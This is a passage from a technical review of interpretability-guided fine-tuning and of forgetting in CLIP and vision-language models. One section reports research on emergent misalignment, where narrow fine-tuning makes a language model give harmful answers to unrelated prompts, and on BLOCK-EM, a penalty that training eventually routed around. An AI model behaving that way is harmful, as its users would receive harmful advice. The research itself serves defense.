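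The study appeared at the EMNLP conference in November 2024, and there seem to be no published replications or later uses of IIT-DAS. Researchers have continued to use IIT without a learned subspace. *CAuSE* (2025) trains an explanation model to match both the internal process and the answers of a classifier that combines several kinds of input, in order to explain the classifier's decisions. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks Applied to Glucose Prediction* (2025) uses IIT to build a causal model into a network that predicts blood glucose for people with type 1 diabetes. Neither application involves teaching a pretrained model a new preference while protecting its other abilities.

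## Other ways interpretability can guide fine-tuning

IIT-DAS trains a new subspace to carry a preference. Other methods find concepts the model already represents and use them to restrict what fine-tuning changes, to keep it from strengthening something unwanted, or to correct a single component. SAE-FT, the concept-based method closest to the CLIP experiment, kept all of CLIP's accuracy on pictures from other datasets, but so did a simple penalty on changing the image embeddings, which uses no concepts. Methods that protect the weights most important to old tasks don't need concepts either.

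### Keeping the features CLIP already has

A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites activations as a few active features out of many. Morelli, Uselis and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models*, train one on the image embeddings of pretrained CLIP and then use it to restrict fine-tuning. In their main experiments, with the CLIP model ViT-B/16, an embedding r has 512 numbers. The autoencoder has 2,048 features and keeps only the 16 strongest for each image:

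s = TopK(W_e r), and r ≈ W_d s

Each column of W_d is the direction of one feature. Many features correspond to something recognisable. For example, one responds to schooners and another to pirate ships.

The researchers then fine-tune the image encoder and a classifier on ImageNet with the usual cross-entropy loss, plus a penalty with two parts. Let r₀ and s₀ be the pretrained model's embedding and features for an image, and r and s those of the model in training. One part of the penalty is

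‖(r − r₀) − W_d(s − s₀)‖²

This is zero if the change in the features fully explains the change in the embedding. The term r − W_d s is the part of the embedding that the autoencoder doesn't reproduce, and the penalty keeps that part unchanged. Morelli and colleagues describe this as keeping changes within the span of the features. But 2,048 directions almost certainly span all 512 dimensions, so the restriction comes from allowing only 16 active features at a time.

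The other part penalises features that were inactive before fine-tuning:

(1/2048) × Σ |s_k|, summed over the features k for which s₀ was zero

Features that were already active can grow or shrink freely. They can't easily disappear, because the autoencoder always keeps 16 features active, so a new one would have to replace any that dropped out. Pretrained CLIP mislabelled one picture of a pirate ship as a schooner; its schooner feature was strongest and its pirate ship feature second. After SAE-FT, both features were still active, but the pirate ship feature was now stronger and the model labelled the picture correctly.

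The main comparison covers ImageNet, four variants of it with shifted images (new photographs, difficult photographs, sketches and artistic renditions) and four other datasets. For those last four (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Caltech-101 and STL-10), the researchers used CLIP's original class texts and no further training, so they work like the transfer tasks in the Concadia experiment. The accuracies were:

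| Method | ImageNet | Shifted variants, average | Other datasets, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained CLIP | 68.3% | 59.5% | 86.7% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 81.3% | 59.1% | 83.1% |
| WiSE-FT | 81.7% | 64.4% | 86.5% |
| StarFT | 82.9% | 64.4% | 87.3% |
| Plain penalty | 82.8% | 64.5% | 87.8% |
| SAE-FT | 82.9% | 64.6% | 87.8% |

StarFT trains both encoders and needs extra texts from a language model. The plain penalty, λ‖r − r₀‖², is the squared distance the embedding has moved, scaled by λ. SAE-FT beats it by 0.1 points on the shifted variants, which equals the standard deviation across SAE-FT's three runs. Morelli and colleagues acknowledge that the gains over the plain penalty are marginal, and argue that the main benefit is control over which features change.

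There is some evidence for that control. Of the features active for an image before fine-tuning, 78% were still active after SAE-FT, 67% after fine-tuning with the plain penalty, 43% after WiSE-FT and 19% after ordinary fine-tuning. The 19% figure probably overstates the loss of concepts, because ordinary fine-tuning moved the embeddings so far that the autoencoder could no longer reconstruct them, making its list of active features unreliable.

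SAE-FT may have an advantage when the pretrained model is bad at the new task. On iWildCam, a set of animal photographs from automatic cameras, pretrained CLIP's F1 score on shifted images was only 11.0. SAE-FT raised it to 38.1, compared with 35.6 for ordinary fine-tuning and 34.7 for the plain penalty. The plain penalty resists every large movement, while SAE-FT lets a weak but useful feature grow. But SAE-FT's score had a standard deviation of 1.6 between runs, and on a set of satellite images SAE-FT and the plain penalty tied at 42.8%.

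SAE-FT is also harder to set up than the plain penalty, which has only one setting to tune. With 32 active features instead of 16, accuracy on ImageNet's artistic renditions fell from 78.5% to 72.0%, almost as low as with ordinary fine-tuning (71.3%). Doubling the number of features in the dictionary lowered it from 78.5% to 76.0%. The researchers didn't retune the penalty's weights for these versions, which may exaggerate the losses. SAE-FT adds only about 5% to computing time on ImageNet.

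General ability was therefore part of the evaluation, but the test was easy. Ordinary fine-tuning reduced CLIP's accuracy on the four other datasets by only about 4%, whereas it reduced the transfer score of the model trained on Concadia by more than 60%. All four datasets consist largely of everyday objects and animals, which ImageNet also contains, so fine-tuning on ImageNet trains much of the ability they measure. It's unclear whether SAE-FT would preserve abilities that the new task doesn't train.

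For the description preference, a developer would also have to extend SAE-FT to the text encoder, which Morelli and colleagues suggest as future work. Even then, the penalty would not prevent all damage. If the text encoder had a feature for proper names, training could weaken it without any penalty because the feature was already active. That could lower the scores of some class names as well as captions.

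### Blocking a concept while the model trains

Developers who know which side effect they want to avoid can try to block it directly. Researchers have tested this mainly on language models, where fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad answers, such as incorrect financial advice, can make a model give harmful answers to unrelated questions. This is called emergent misalignment.

Concept ablation fine-tuning, which Casademunt and colleagues proposed in 2025, removes chosen directions from the activations while the model trains. For a direction d of length 1, the activation h becomes

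h − (d · h)d

If h is (3, 1) and d is (1, 0), for instance, the later layers receive (0, 1). They can't use the concept to lower the loss, and the gradient they send back to earlier layers has no component along d. Training therefore doesn't directly strengthen the concept, though weight changes that lower the loss in other ways can still strengthen it as a side effect.

*BLOCK-EM* (Ustaomeroglu and Qu, 2026) describes a related method that leaves the concept in place and penalises the model for strengthening it. To find the features to penalise, the researchers damaged Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by fine-tuning it on incorrect financial advice, then ran the original and damaged models on 44 test prompts. They used a sparse autoencoder with more than 60,000 features to identify which ones had become much more or less active.

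A feature can change during fine-tuning without causing the harmful answers, so the researchers next tested each feature's effect. They checked whether adding its direction to the original model's activations made harmful answers more common, and whether subtracting it from the damaged model's activations made them rarer. They ranked the features that passed by how much each could change the model's behaviour before too many answers (10%, for example) became incoherent.

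Fine-tuning then starts again from the original model with an added loss. For a feature that had become more active in the damaged model, it is

λ × max(0, z − z₀)²

where z is the feature's activation in the model being trained and z₀ its activation in a frozen copy of the original. If z₀ is 0.5 and z rises to 0.8, the penalty is 0.09λ. If z falls to 0.2, there is no penalty. Features that had become less active get the same loss with z and z₀ exchanged.

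Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained models in six domains using features found on financial advice alone. At a high λ, misaligned answers outside the training domain fell by 93%, while the share of incoherent answers rose by 2.7 percentage points and performance on the training task fell by about 4%. This is impressive because the training task was itself to give bad answers, so the model had to learn a bad habit in one domain without extending it to others. They also report a better trade-off than with a KL penalty, altered training prompts or steering. But they measured general quality by the rates of incoherent answers and refusals, as judged by language models, which doesn't show whether a model has kept its knowledge or its ability to reason.

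When the researchers trained well past the usual length, misalignment also came back despite the penalty. They found signs that the model was producing the same behaviour through other features or layers. A block that works for one epoch might therefore fail in preference training like that of Zur and colleagues, who deliberately trained for ten epochs, long after the preference had converged.

Simpler methods can also prevent much of the misalignment. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found consistent misalignment in only 2 of 12 open models. The models learned their target tasks before they became misaligned, so stopping early avoided the problem in most cases while keeping over 90% of task performance. A lower learning rate, an option when developers can't save intermediate versions, removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of task performance. In *In-Training Defenses against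 Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025), mixing in safety examples whose predictability differs greatly between an aligned model and a misaligned one worked best overall. These results come from different models and tests, so they don't show whether BLOCK-EM is better, but early stopping is worth trying first.

Blocking would be hard to apply to the damage in CLIP. Emergent misalignment involves a few features that become too strong, whereas a CLIP model that can no longer tell dishes or dog breeds apart has probably lost many small distinctions. A developer could list features for all these distinctions and penalise any weakening, but this would be similar to SAE-FT or a plain penalty on the whole embedding. Blocking seems better suited to a specific side effect, such as a general bonus for texts written like alt text.

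### Correcting the attention heads behind an error

Locate-Then-Correct changes a few parts of a trained CLIP model without changing its weights. Yeo, Mao and colleagues designed it in *Debiasing CLIP* (2025) to correct associations that CLIP learned from its pretraining data, such as the one between water birds and water. On Waterbirds, a dataset of land and water birds shown against both land and water backgrounds, CLIP often chooses the label that matches the background.

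The method works on attention heads, the units in each attention layer that separately move information between parts of the image. ViT-B/16's image encoder has 144 heads. The encoder's output is the sum of contributions from the heads and the other layers, so one can compare a single head's contribution with the class texts. Its similarity to "waterbird" minus its similarity to "landbird" measures how far the head shifts the decision toward "waterbird".

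To select heads, the researchers use only pictures where bird and background don't match, and divide them by whether CLIP labelled them correctly. For each picture they mark the head that contributes most to the decision. A head counts as spurious if

share of wrong pictures where it is marked − share of right pictures where it is marked > 1/n

where n is the number of heads marked at least once. Suppose n is 8, which gives a threshold of 0.125. A head marked in 40% of the wrong pictures and 10% of the right ones has a difference of 0.30, so it counts as spurious. A head with the opposite shares counts as a class head, because it seems to recognise the bird itself.

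The correction replaces each spurious head's output with its average over the dataset, so that it no longer depends on the picture. For the class heads, the researchers ask a language model for visual differences between the two kinds of bird, turn each difference into a direction u with the text encoder, and add to the head's output z its component along u:

z + u(z · u)/(u · u)

This doubles that component. For the group of pictures on which each model did worst, the accuracies were:

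| Change to the model | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 | ViT-H/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.7% | 44.5% | 50.3% |
| Spurious heads averaged | 62.5% | 51.8% | 60.5% |
| Class heads strengthened | 67.3% | 72.9% | 69.7% |
| Both | 73.3% | 74.6% | 71.3% |
| Both, on random heads | 36.9% | 15.2% | 43.1% |

Average accuracy over all groups rose too, for example from 72.3% to 84.1% for ViT-L/14. The choice of heads matters a great deal, since the same operations on random heads made all three models worse (last row). Strengthening the class heads helped more than removing the spurious ones, so most of the improvement didn't come from deleting a bad association. The lead over the best other training-free method ranged from 1.3 points for ViT-L/14 to 10.6 for ViT-H/14.

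The gender test compared CLIP's accuracy at recognising occupations in pictures of men and women. For the ten occupations with the largest gaps, the average gap in ViT-B/16 fell from 74.0 to 10.0 points. Using the same heads also reduced gender imbalance when CLIP searched a different set of faces for concepts such as "evil". The imbalance roughly halved in ViT-B/16 but fell only slightly in the two larger models.

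These tests measure the target problem, not general ability. The closest to a broader test is CounterAnimal, which shows animals in unusual surroundings and lets the model choose among all 1,000 ImageNet classes. Locate-Then-Correct improved accuracy there by 0.2 to 1.1 points. Yeo and colleagues also report the gap between this accuracy and accuracy on pictures in usual surroundings, but the gap and the accuracy add up to nearly the same total for every method (75.9% for ViT-B/16 with or without the correction). They therefore seem to have used the original model's accuracy on usual pictures throughout, which would hide any loss on those pictures. Testing the corrected model on Food101 or CIFAR-100 would be easy and would reveal more about its general ability.

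It is plausible that some heads do more harm than good on a given task. *Not All Attention Heads Are What You Need* (2025) switched off each of the 144 heads in a CLIP model in turn and found that removing one could raise average retrieval performance by up to 1.2%. But a head that hurts retrieval may help with other tasks.

### When a concept and an ability share a head

In *Pruning the Paradox*, Madasu, Lal and Howard (2025) provide the most direct evidence of such sharing in CLIP. They used an existing algorithm to choose five short texts that match the output of each head in the last four layers, then used ChatGPT to give each set of texts a common label, such as "animals" or "locations". A head's Concept Consistency Score is the number of its five texts that all three language models used as judges classify as fitting the label.

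The researchers then switched off the heads that scored 5 and, separately, those that scored 0 or 1. For OpenAI's ViT-B/32, the model in the Concadia experiment, zero-shot accuracy changed as follows:

| Test | All heads | Without consistent heads | Without inconsistent heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food101 | 84.0% | 73.4% | 82.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 65.1% | 56.1% | 62.4% |
| ImageNet-R | 69.1% | 54.5% | 64.5% |
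| Country-211 (locations) | 17.2% | 11.5% | 16.3% |

The two columns on the right aren't a fair comparison, because this model has eight consistent heads and only four inconsistent ones. A better control was to switch off as many random heads as there were consistent ones. Over five repeats, this did much less damage than switching off the consistent heads. The largest models were more robust, which suggests that they spread their abilities over more heads.

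Removing the consistent heads also tended to reduce social bias. MaxSkew, the bias measure, is higher the more one gender or racial group dominates the top pictures that CLIP finds for an occupation. For OpenAI's ViT-B/16 on a dataset of faces, it fell from 64.6 to 55.6 for race and from 40.2 to 38.2 for gender. These reductions were modest, and the same removal greatly lowered the model's CIFAR-100 accuracy, from 68.2% to 51.7%.

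The results support a weaker claim than Madasu and colleagues' conclusion that the heads most important for performance are also the main source of bias. Although they describe the reductions in bias as consistent, bias rose in some cases, for example from 0.8 to 2.0 for gender in ViT-B/16 on a second dataset. The bias results also have no control with random heads, so some of the reduction could simply reflect a worse model. A search that becomes less accurate for any reason may return a more even mix of groups.

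The sharing is still a serious problem for methods that edit one component. In ViT-B/16, switching off only the heads labelled "locations" lowered accuracy on Country-211 from 22.8% to 14.1%, while switching off heads for unrelated concepts had little effect. A developer who removed the location heads to stop CLIP from classifying birds by their background would also make it worse at recognising places.

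Only some associations seem to be separable from the concepts they connect. Yeo and colleagues found that their spurious heads for the birds mainly encoded the link between background and bird. Averaging these heads made the model worse at recognising the background, but much less so than averaging the heads that encode the background itself. For gender, the spurious heads were the same ones that encode gender, so reducing the bias may also have made the model worse at recognising gender. That could be a problem for image descriptions, where it is often useful to say whether a picture shows a man or a woman.

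### Whether finding a concept shows where to change it

All of these methods assume that the place where a model represents something is a good place to change it. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this assumption on facts in the language model GPT-J and found no support for it.

Causal tracing locates facts in a model. In one example, the model completes "The Space Needle is in the city of" with "Seattle" at a probability of 0.92. Adding noise to the tokens for "Space Needle" lowers this to 0.001. The researcher then restores the original activations at one place in the model. If most of the probability returns, those activations carry the fact.

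The researchers also edited each fact with ROME, a method that makes a rank-one change to the weights of one layer so that the model gives a chosen false answer. They scored each edit by dividing the increase in the false answer's probability by the largest possible increase. If the probability rises from 0.2 to 0.8, it has increased by 0.6 out of a possible 0.8, so the score is 0.75.

Across 652 facts, the choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success. The tracing result alone explained 1.6%, and adding it to the choice of layer raised the total only to 94.8%. At layer 6, ROME's default, edits were slightly less successful where tracing found more of the fact (a correlation of −0.13).

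Tracing predicted little about editing success partly because editing worked almost everywhere. Average success was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, which left little variation to predict. The choice of layer explained a large share of the variation in success, but probably mostly because of the poor results at the last layer. The main finding is therefore that success hardly depends on where the edit is made, rather than that editing works in the wrong places.

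Hase and colleagues report that their result also holds for other measures of editing, including whether similar facts stay the same (an edit about Paris should not affect Marseille). This counts against the main hope behind confining a preference, which is that editing at the traced location causes fewer side effects. They also tried four other kinds of edit. Tracing did predict success to some extent for the one designed to resemble tracing most closely, but the choice of layer was still a far better predictor.

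Later work doesn't settle the dispute, but it suggests when location matters. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025), which judges a location by the best edit training can find there, supports the sceptical side. If training can find an equally good edit elsewhere, a successful edit is weak evidence of where the model stores something. The random-head test of Locate-Then-Correct supports the other side, because the choice of heads determined whether the correction helped or did harm.

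Optimisation is one likely reason for the difference. ROME searches for whatever weight change produces the desired answer, so it can compensate for a poor location. Locate-Then-Correct applies fixed operations, averaging one output and strengthening another, so it can't compensate when the wrong head is chosen. Fine-tuning is also optimisation, and the return of misalignment under BLOCK-EM fits this explanation, since training seems to have bypassed the blocked features.

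The objection applies less to IIT-DAS than it would to an editing method, because IIT-DAS creates its subspace through training instead of locating an existing one. Zur and colleagues also chose the layer based on results, an approach the GPT-J experiments support. But the objection still applies to any claim that this layer or subspace protects other abilities better than another would.

### Adding a vector instead of changing the weights

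If fine-tuning moves a concept's activations in a consistent direction, a developer might get the same effect by adding that movement to the original model's activations. Khayatan, Shukor and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Fine-tuning Representation Shift for Multimodal LLMs Steering*, tested this on LLaVA, which combines a CLIP image encoder with a language model and writes text about pictures. They fine-tuned it on three sets of captions that emphasise places, colours or sentiments.

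For a word such as "bus", they collected activations from many pictures and grouped them into 20 clusters, which they treated as concepts. The shift vector for a cluster is the average change from the original model's activation a to the fine-tuned model's activation b:

Δ = average of (b − a) over the pictures in the cluster

They added Δ to each original concept, decoded the result and its counterpart in the fine-tuned model into words, and counted the words the two shared. Most concepts shared more words with their fine-tuned counterparts after the shift than before it, but the match was only partial. The match was better when the individual pictures had moved in similar directions (a correlation of 0.65 for the colour training).

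A shift vector that only partly matches the changes from fine-tuning can only partly reproduce or undo them. Suppose fine-tuning moves two pictures' activations by (2, 1) and (2, −1). The average shift is (2, 0), and subtracting it still leaves the activations (0, 1) and (0, −1) away from where they began. Subtracting the vector would remove what the changes have in common but leave the rest, which may include much of the damage to other abilities. The reliable way to reverse fine-tuning is to keep a copy of the old weights and restore it, or, with LoRA, to remove the correction. Adding a vector to the original model's activations is fully reversible because the weights never change.

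The researchers also used vectors to steer the model without any fine-tuning, computing them from groups of examples with and without the desired kind of answer. To check for side effects, they measured accuracy on three types of question about pictures:

| Intended change of answer | Yes/no questions | Number questions | Other questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.8% | 58.5% | 71.1% |
| "Yes" to "No" | 69.0% | 56.8% | 69.0% |
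| "1" to "3" | 90.7% | 54.5% | 71.1% |
| "White" to "Black" | 90.4% | 58.4% | 58.4% |

The large losses are where one would expect, since the vectors turn correct answers into wrong ones. Elsewhere, accuracy fell by at most about two points. This tests general ability only narrowly, because all the questions come from the same dataset.

Steering the style of captions is closer to a preference for descriptions. A colour vector raised the number of captions that mention colours from 1,309 to 2,561, and a place vector raised the number that mention places from 430 to 796. The place vector also lowered the number of colour captions to 1,077, so the styles weren't independent. A sentiment vector had a much smaller absolute effect, raising the number of sentiment captions from 2 to 48.

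In CLIP, the effect of such a vector would depend on which encoder's output it is added to. Adding the same vector v to every text embedding, before CLIP normalises its length, raises each text's dot product with a given image by the same amount. Descriptions would gain no direct advantage over captions. Adding v to every image embedding instead gives

(I(x) + v) · T(t) = I(x) · T(t) + v · T(t)

The added term depends on the text but not on the image, like the bonus g(t) in the earlier example. Normalising the new image embedding doesn't change how the texts rank for that image. One could take v from the difference between the average embeddings of Concadia's descriptions and captions. Adjusting its length would then trade preference accuracy against the transfer score, much as the singular-value control does for a trained layer.

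This would be very easy to try and could be undone at any time. Its preference accuracy might be much lower than 86% or 90%, because a single direction may not separate descriptions from captions well. Like any bonus that ignores the image, it would also need a retrieval test. But if it came close to IIT-DAS on both measures, there would be little reason to train a subspace.

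## Forgetting in multimodal models that generate text

CLIP only scores the texts it is given, while models such as LLaVA and Qwen2.5-VL write their own answers about a picture. After fine-tuning, such a model can score lower on a benchmark because it has lost knowledge or because it answers differently. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 suggest that changes in how models answer account for much of the drop, and that a lower learning rate or a careful choice of which weights to train can prevent most of it. Most of these experiments involved new tasks rather than new preferences, so their results apply only partly to preference fine-tuning.

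### From a picture to a written answer

A multimodal model that generates text has three parts. An image encoder turns the picture into a sequence of embeddings, a projector converts them to the language model's input size, and the language model processes them together with the question. The language model then computes a probability for every possible next token, adds one token to the answer, and repeats.

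Many benchmarks check whether the text a model generates matches the expected answer. If a question asks which animal a picture shows, and the right answer is "B", the letter for "cat", a model that writes "There is 1 cat in this image" gets no credit even though it has recognised the cat. CLIP can't fail this way because zero-shot classification picks the class text with the highest score.

### Five new skills in a row

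In *How To Teach Large Multimodal Models New Skills*, Zhu, Gong and colleagues (2025) taught models five skills one after another: identifying birds, counting objects, answering medical questions, reading text in pictures and telling the time from clocks. They used supervised fine-tuning, which raises the probability of each token in a given answer, and trained on each of the 107,910 examples once. After each skill, they tested the models on eight general benchmarks, which include questions about diagrams, charts, documents and science.

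For LLaVA-OneVision, a model with about 8 billion parameters, the average scores on the general benchmarks were:

| After training on | Whole language model trained | Only its attention weights trained |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 76.4 | 76.4 |
| Birds | 76.3 | 76.7 |
| Counting | 66.4 | 76.3 |
| Medical questions | 74.3 | 76.3 |
| Reading text | 74.1 | 76.9 |
| Clocks | 66.9 | 76.5 |

When the whole language model was trained, it lost 9.9 points after training on counting and regained 7.9 of them after training on medical questions. Its score for reading text in pictures also fell after counting, from 76.6 to 60.5, then rose to 74.7 after the medical questions, before the model had trained on reading. The medical questions can hardly have taught it to read again, so most of that ability must have survived the training on counting.

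A single score at the end of training therefore depends heavily on which task came last. The final loss was 9.5 points in the order shown, but it averaged 23.3 across three orders, so the other two, one of which ended with counting, averaged about 30.

### The counting-bias probe

Zhu and colleagues suspected that counting had made the model too inclined to write numbers. To test this, they had it caption 100 pictures unrelated to counting. At each position in a caption, they recorded the highest probability that the model gave to any of 38 number tokens, such as "2" or "three". They averaged these values over each caption and then over the pictures.

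In an invented example, the model writes "There are 2 boots", and the highest probability it gives any number at each of the four positions is 0.02, 0.02, 0.95 and 0.01. The caption's value is the mean of these, 0.25. The value of "A pair of boots" is 0.01 if the highest probability is 0.01 at every position.

The bias rose sharply during training on counting when the researchers trained the whole language model, but stayed near its original level when they trained only the attention weights. Across training steps and methods, the bias had a rank correlation of −0.84 with the general benchmark scores. It fell back during the medical training, as the scores recovered. After training on counting, one model described a pair of knitted boots as "There are 2 boots that are grey and orange", but it returned to an ordinary caption after training on the medical questions.

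The correlation is weaker evidence than its size suggests, because many of the points come from successive steps of the same training run, and any two quantities that drift during training will correlate. The recovery is more convincing, since unrelated training can undo a habit but can't easily restore lost knowledge. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the recovery was incomplete because the medical questions introduced a smaller bias of their own, but some real loss of knowledge could explain the remaining gap equally well.

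### Two recipes that limit the drift

Each layer of the language model has an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token separately. In these models the MLP computes

W_down(φ(xW_gate) ⊙ (xW_up))

where φ is a fixed nonlinear function and ⊙ multiplies the two lists of numbers entry by entry. Roughly, the gate and up matrices detect features, and the down matrix writes the result back into the activations that determine the next token.

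Zhu and colleagues found that most of the shift in the output came from the MLPs, especially in the last four or five layers. They reasoned that freezing the down matrix should therefore reduce the bias and the forgetting, and it did when they tested it. Because they made this prediction before seeing the result, their explanation is more credible than if they had devised it afterward. They recommend training only the attention weights, or only the gate and up matrices.

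The next table compares the recipes with training the whole language model. For each model, it gives the average gain on each skill right after training on it, followed by the change on the general benchmarks after all five skills (in points):

| What trains | LLaVA-OneVision | LLaVA-NeXT | Qwen2.5-VL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole language model | +31.8 / −23.3 | +36.2 / −35.9 | +16.8 / −24.6 |
| Attention only | +24.9 / −0.6 | +28.3 / −7.7 | +16.1 / +0.6 |
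| Gate and up only | +30.5 / −2.1 | +28.0 / −8.7 | +16.8 / −4.6 |

Both recipes prevented most of the forgetting in all three models, though LLaVA-NeXT still lost about 8 points. For Qwen2.5-VL, training only the attention weights caused almost no loss in either column. The models have 7 or 8 billion parameters, and Zhu and colleagues didn't test much larger ones.

Training all the MLP weights with a KL penalty for departing from the model's previous answers did nearly as well as training only the gate and up matrices. In the original order of skills, the penalty gave a final average of 71.0 on the five skills and 75.9 on the general benchmarks, compared with 73.4 and 76.2 for training only the gate and up matrices. The penalty needs a second copy of the model during training, which roughly halved the training speed.

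LoRA did worse, with 60.8 on the skills and 72.2 on the general benchmarks. The researchers applied it only to the MLPs, whereas Zur and colleagues applied it only to CLIP's attention weights. The attention recipe caused less forgetting than this version of LoRA, even though it trained more parameters and had no limit on rank. This supports the idea that LoRA limited forgetting in CLIP partly because it left the MLPs unchanged, although CLIP's encoders may not behave like a language model.

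When Zhu and colleagues trained only the image encoder of LLaVA-OneVision, scores on general benchmarks fell by 10.8 points. The language model's weights hadn't changed, so changes in its writing habits can't explain all forgetting. The encoder probably gave the language model different or poorer information about the picture.

### Learning from the model's own answers

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on answers that someone else has written. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning, trains it on its own. As *S-GRPO* (2026) describes the method, the model writes several answers to the same question and an automatic checker gives each one a reward r. The advantage of an answer is its reward compared with the rest of the group, usually

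(r − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

If one of four answers is right and earns 1 while the others earn 0, the right answer's advantage is 1.73 and each wrong answer's is −0.58. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. It also limits the size of each update and penalises KL divergence from a reference model. If all four answers are right, or all four are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

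Training on a model's own answers may change it less because the model doesn't have to adopt anyone else's wording. Suppose it gives the right answer in its usual wording 50% of the time, the right answer in the dataset's wording 1% of the time, and a wrong answer otherwise. Supervised fine-tuning pushes the 1% towards 100%, and a model that reached 100% would have a KL divergence of log(1/0.01), or 4.6, from the original. If the model instead stopped giving wrong answers and kept its two right wordings in the same proportion, the divergence would be only log(1/0.51), or 0.67. A checker that accepts both wordings would reward the two models equally. GRPO doesn't guarantee the smaller change, but it mostly reinforces the usual wording because the model writes it far more often than the dataset's.

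*On-Policy Adaptation Mitigates Hyperparameter-Sensitive Forgetting in Vision-Language Models* compares GRPO with supervised fine-tuning on Qwen2.5-VL, which the researchers trained to classify the small images of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 at various learning rates and for various lengths of time. GRPO consistently caused very little forgetting. The amount caused by supervised fine-tuning depended strongly on the settings. High learning rates improved accuracy on the new images but caused severe losses elsewhere.

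The researchers also trained the older Qwen2-VL on spatial reasoning with either supervised fine-tuning or GRPO, then took out its image encoder and retrained the encoder separately. Even after this retraining, the encoder from supervised fine-tuning did worse than the pretrained one, while the encoder from GRPO did about as well as the pretrained one. Supervised fine-tuning can therefore do damage that a change in answering habits doesn't explain.

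*Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training* (2025) compares supervised fine-tuning with GRPO on a sequence of tasks. On a measure of forgetting where 0 means no loss on earlier tasks, the 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL scored −4.4 with supervised fine-tuning and −0.4 with GRPO. Mixing in old examples at a rate of 25% raised the supervised fine-tuning score only to −2.8. GRPO also had higher average accuracy (74.4% compared with 70.5%), so its reduced forgetting wasn't merely a result of learning less.

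#### Does the KL penalty explain it?

GRPO differs from supervised fine-tuning in both its data and its KL penalty. *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) separated the effects of the two in text-only language models and attributes the better retention to training on the model's own answers, not to the penalty. Answers that came only approximately from the current model also helped, and they take less computation to produce because the model doesn't have to write new ones at every step.

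For models with images the evidence is mixed. The reinforcement fine-tuning study tested GRPO without the penalty on POPE, a benchmark that asks whether a given object is in a picture:

| Model | Reasons before answering | Answers directly |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 86.6 | 82.2 |
| GRPO | 88.5 | 84.0 |
| GRPO without the KL penalty | 74.2 | 87.6 |

Without the penalty, the model's score fell 12.4 points when it reasoned first and rose 5.4 points when it answered directly. The model could evidently still recognise the objects, so the loss came from how it reached or wrote its answers. Running only one of the two tests would have led to the wrong conclusion about the penalty.

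*RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) challenges the idea that reinforcement learning prevents forgetting. Its benchmark uses recent tasks that are unfamiliar to the model and that it initially does poorly on. Training on these tasks with either method caused catastrophic forgetting in Qwen3-VL-4B. The KL penalty didn't prevent the forgetting, and it made the new tasks harder to learn.

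The earlier example suggests why familiarity matters. If a model gives a right answer with probability p, training it to always be right requires a KL divergence of at least log(1/p) from the original model. At 51% this minimum is 0.67, but at 1% it is 4.6, as large as the change from supervised fine-tuning in that example. GRPO's advantage should therefore shrink on tasks that the model rarely gets right before training. A large change on the new task need not damage other answers, but it makes damage more likely when all the questions use the same weights.

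The type of model also seems to matter. *Simple Recipe Works* (2026) reports that, in models that control robots from images and instructions, reinforcement learning kept forgetting low only when used with a large pretrained model and LoRA.

### When supervised fine-tuning is almost harmless

Li, Zhang and colleagues, in *Fine-tuning VLMs Without Forgetting Is Easier Than You Think*, argue that supervised fine-tuning does little harm with sensible settings. They turned ImageNet into multiple-choice questions with four options, using CLIP to find tempting wrong ones, and trained the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL on them. Before training, it answered 80.1% of these questions correctly and averaged 61.8% on two general benchmarks, MMMU and VMCBench. Afterwards, the results were:

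| What trained | Learning rate | ImageNet questions | Change on general benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 0.00001 | 91.6% | −33.6 points |
| Language model | 0.000001 | 91.4% | −1.5 points |
| Language model, with LoRA | 0.0001 | 91.1% | −3.0 points |
| Image encoder | 0.000001 | 91.0% | +0.5 points |

Lowering the learning rate by a factor of ten reduced the score on the new task by 0.2 points and prevented nearly all of the forgetting. The low rate also worked when the new task was unfamiliar. On microscope pictures of blood cells, with six options per question, accuracy rose from 18%, about chance level, to 84%, while the general benchmarks fell by only 0.6 points. A model can therefore learn an unfamiliar task without forgetting much, at least with multiple-choice questions.

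One weakness remained at the low rate. When the questions were new but the pictures resembled the training pictures, accuracy fell from 53.4% to 43.0%. These questions ask for facts about the object in an ImageNet picture, such as where an animal lives. (The paper's summary table lists a gain of 1.06 points here, but that figure matches a different test, so the column seems to be mislabelled.)

Li and colleagues suspected that the model had learned to name the object whatever the question, so they replaced one wrong option in each question with the object's name. This lowered accuracy by 11 points, to 42.1%, before fine-tuning and by 37 points, to 5.6%, afterward. The fine-tuned model was clearly ignoring the question and choosing the name. This behavior doesn't fully explain the original loss of 10 points, though, because the name presumably wasn't among the options in the unaltered test.

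Mixing other kinds of questions into the training data largely solved the problem. The best addition was LLaVA-665K, a broad collection of instructions about pictures. When half the training data came from this collection, accuracy on the factual questions improved markedly, and accuracy on ImageNet stayed within about a point. Adding more flower pictures with the same type of question helped very little, so the variety of questions mattered more than the variety of pictures.

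#### Why the findings differ

The learning rate explains much of the apparent conflict with the five-skill study. Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL at 0.00002, which is twice the rate at which Li and colleagues' model lost more than half of its accuracy on the general benchmarks, and 20 times the rate that did almost no harm. In the comparison with GRPO on CIFAR pictures, too, supervised fine-tuning caused severe forgetting only with some settings. A poorly chosen learning rate causes less forgetting with GRPO than with supervised fine-tuning, but GRPO won't necessarily do better when the rate is well chosen.

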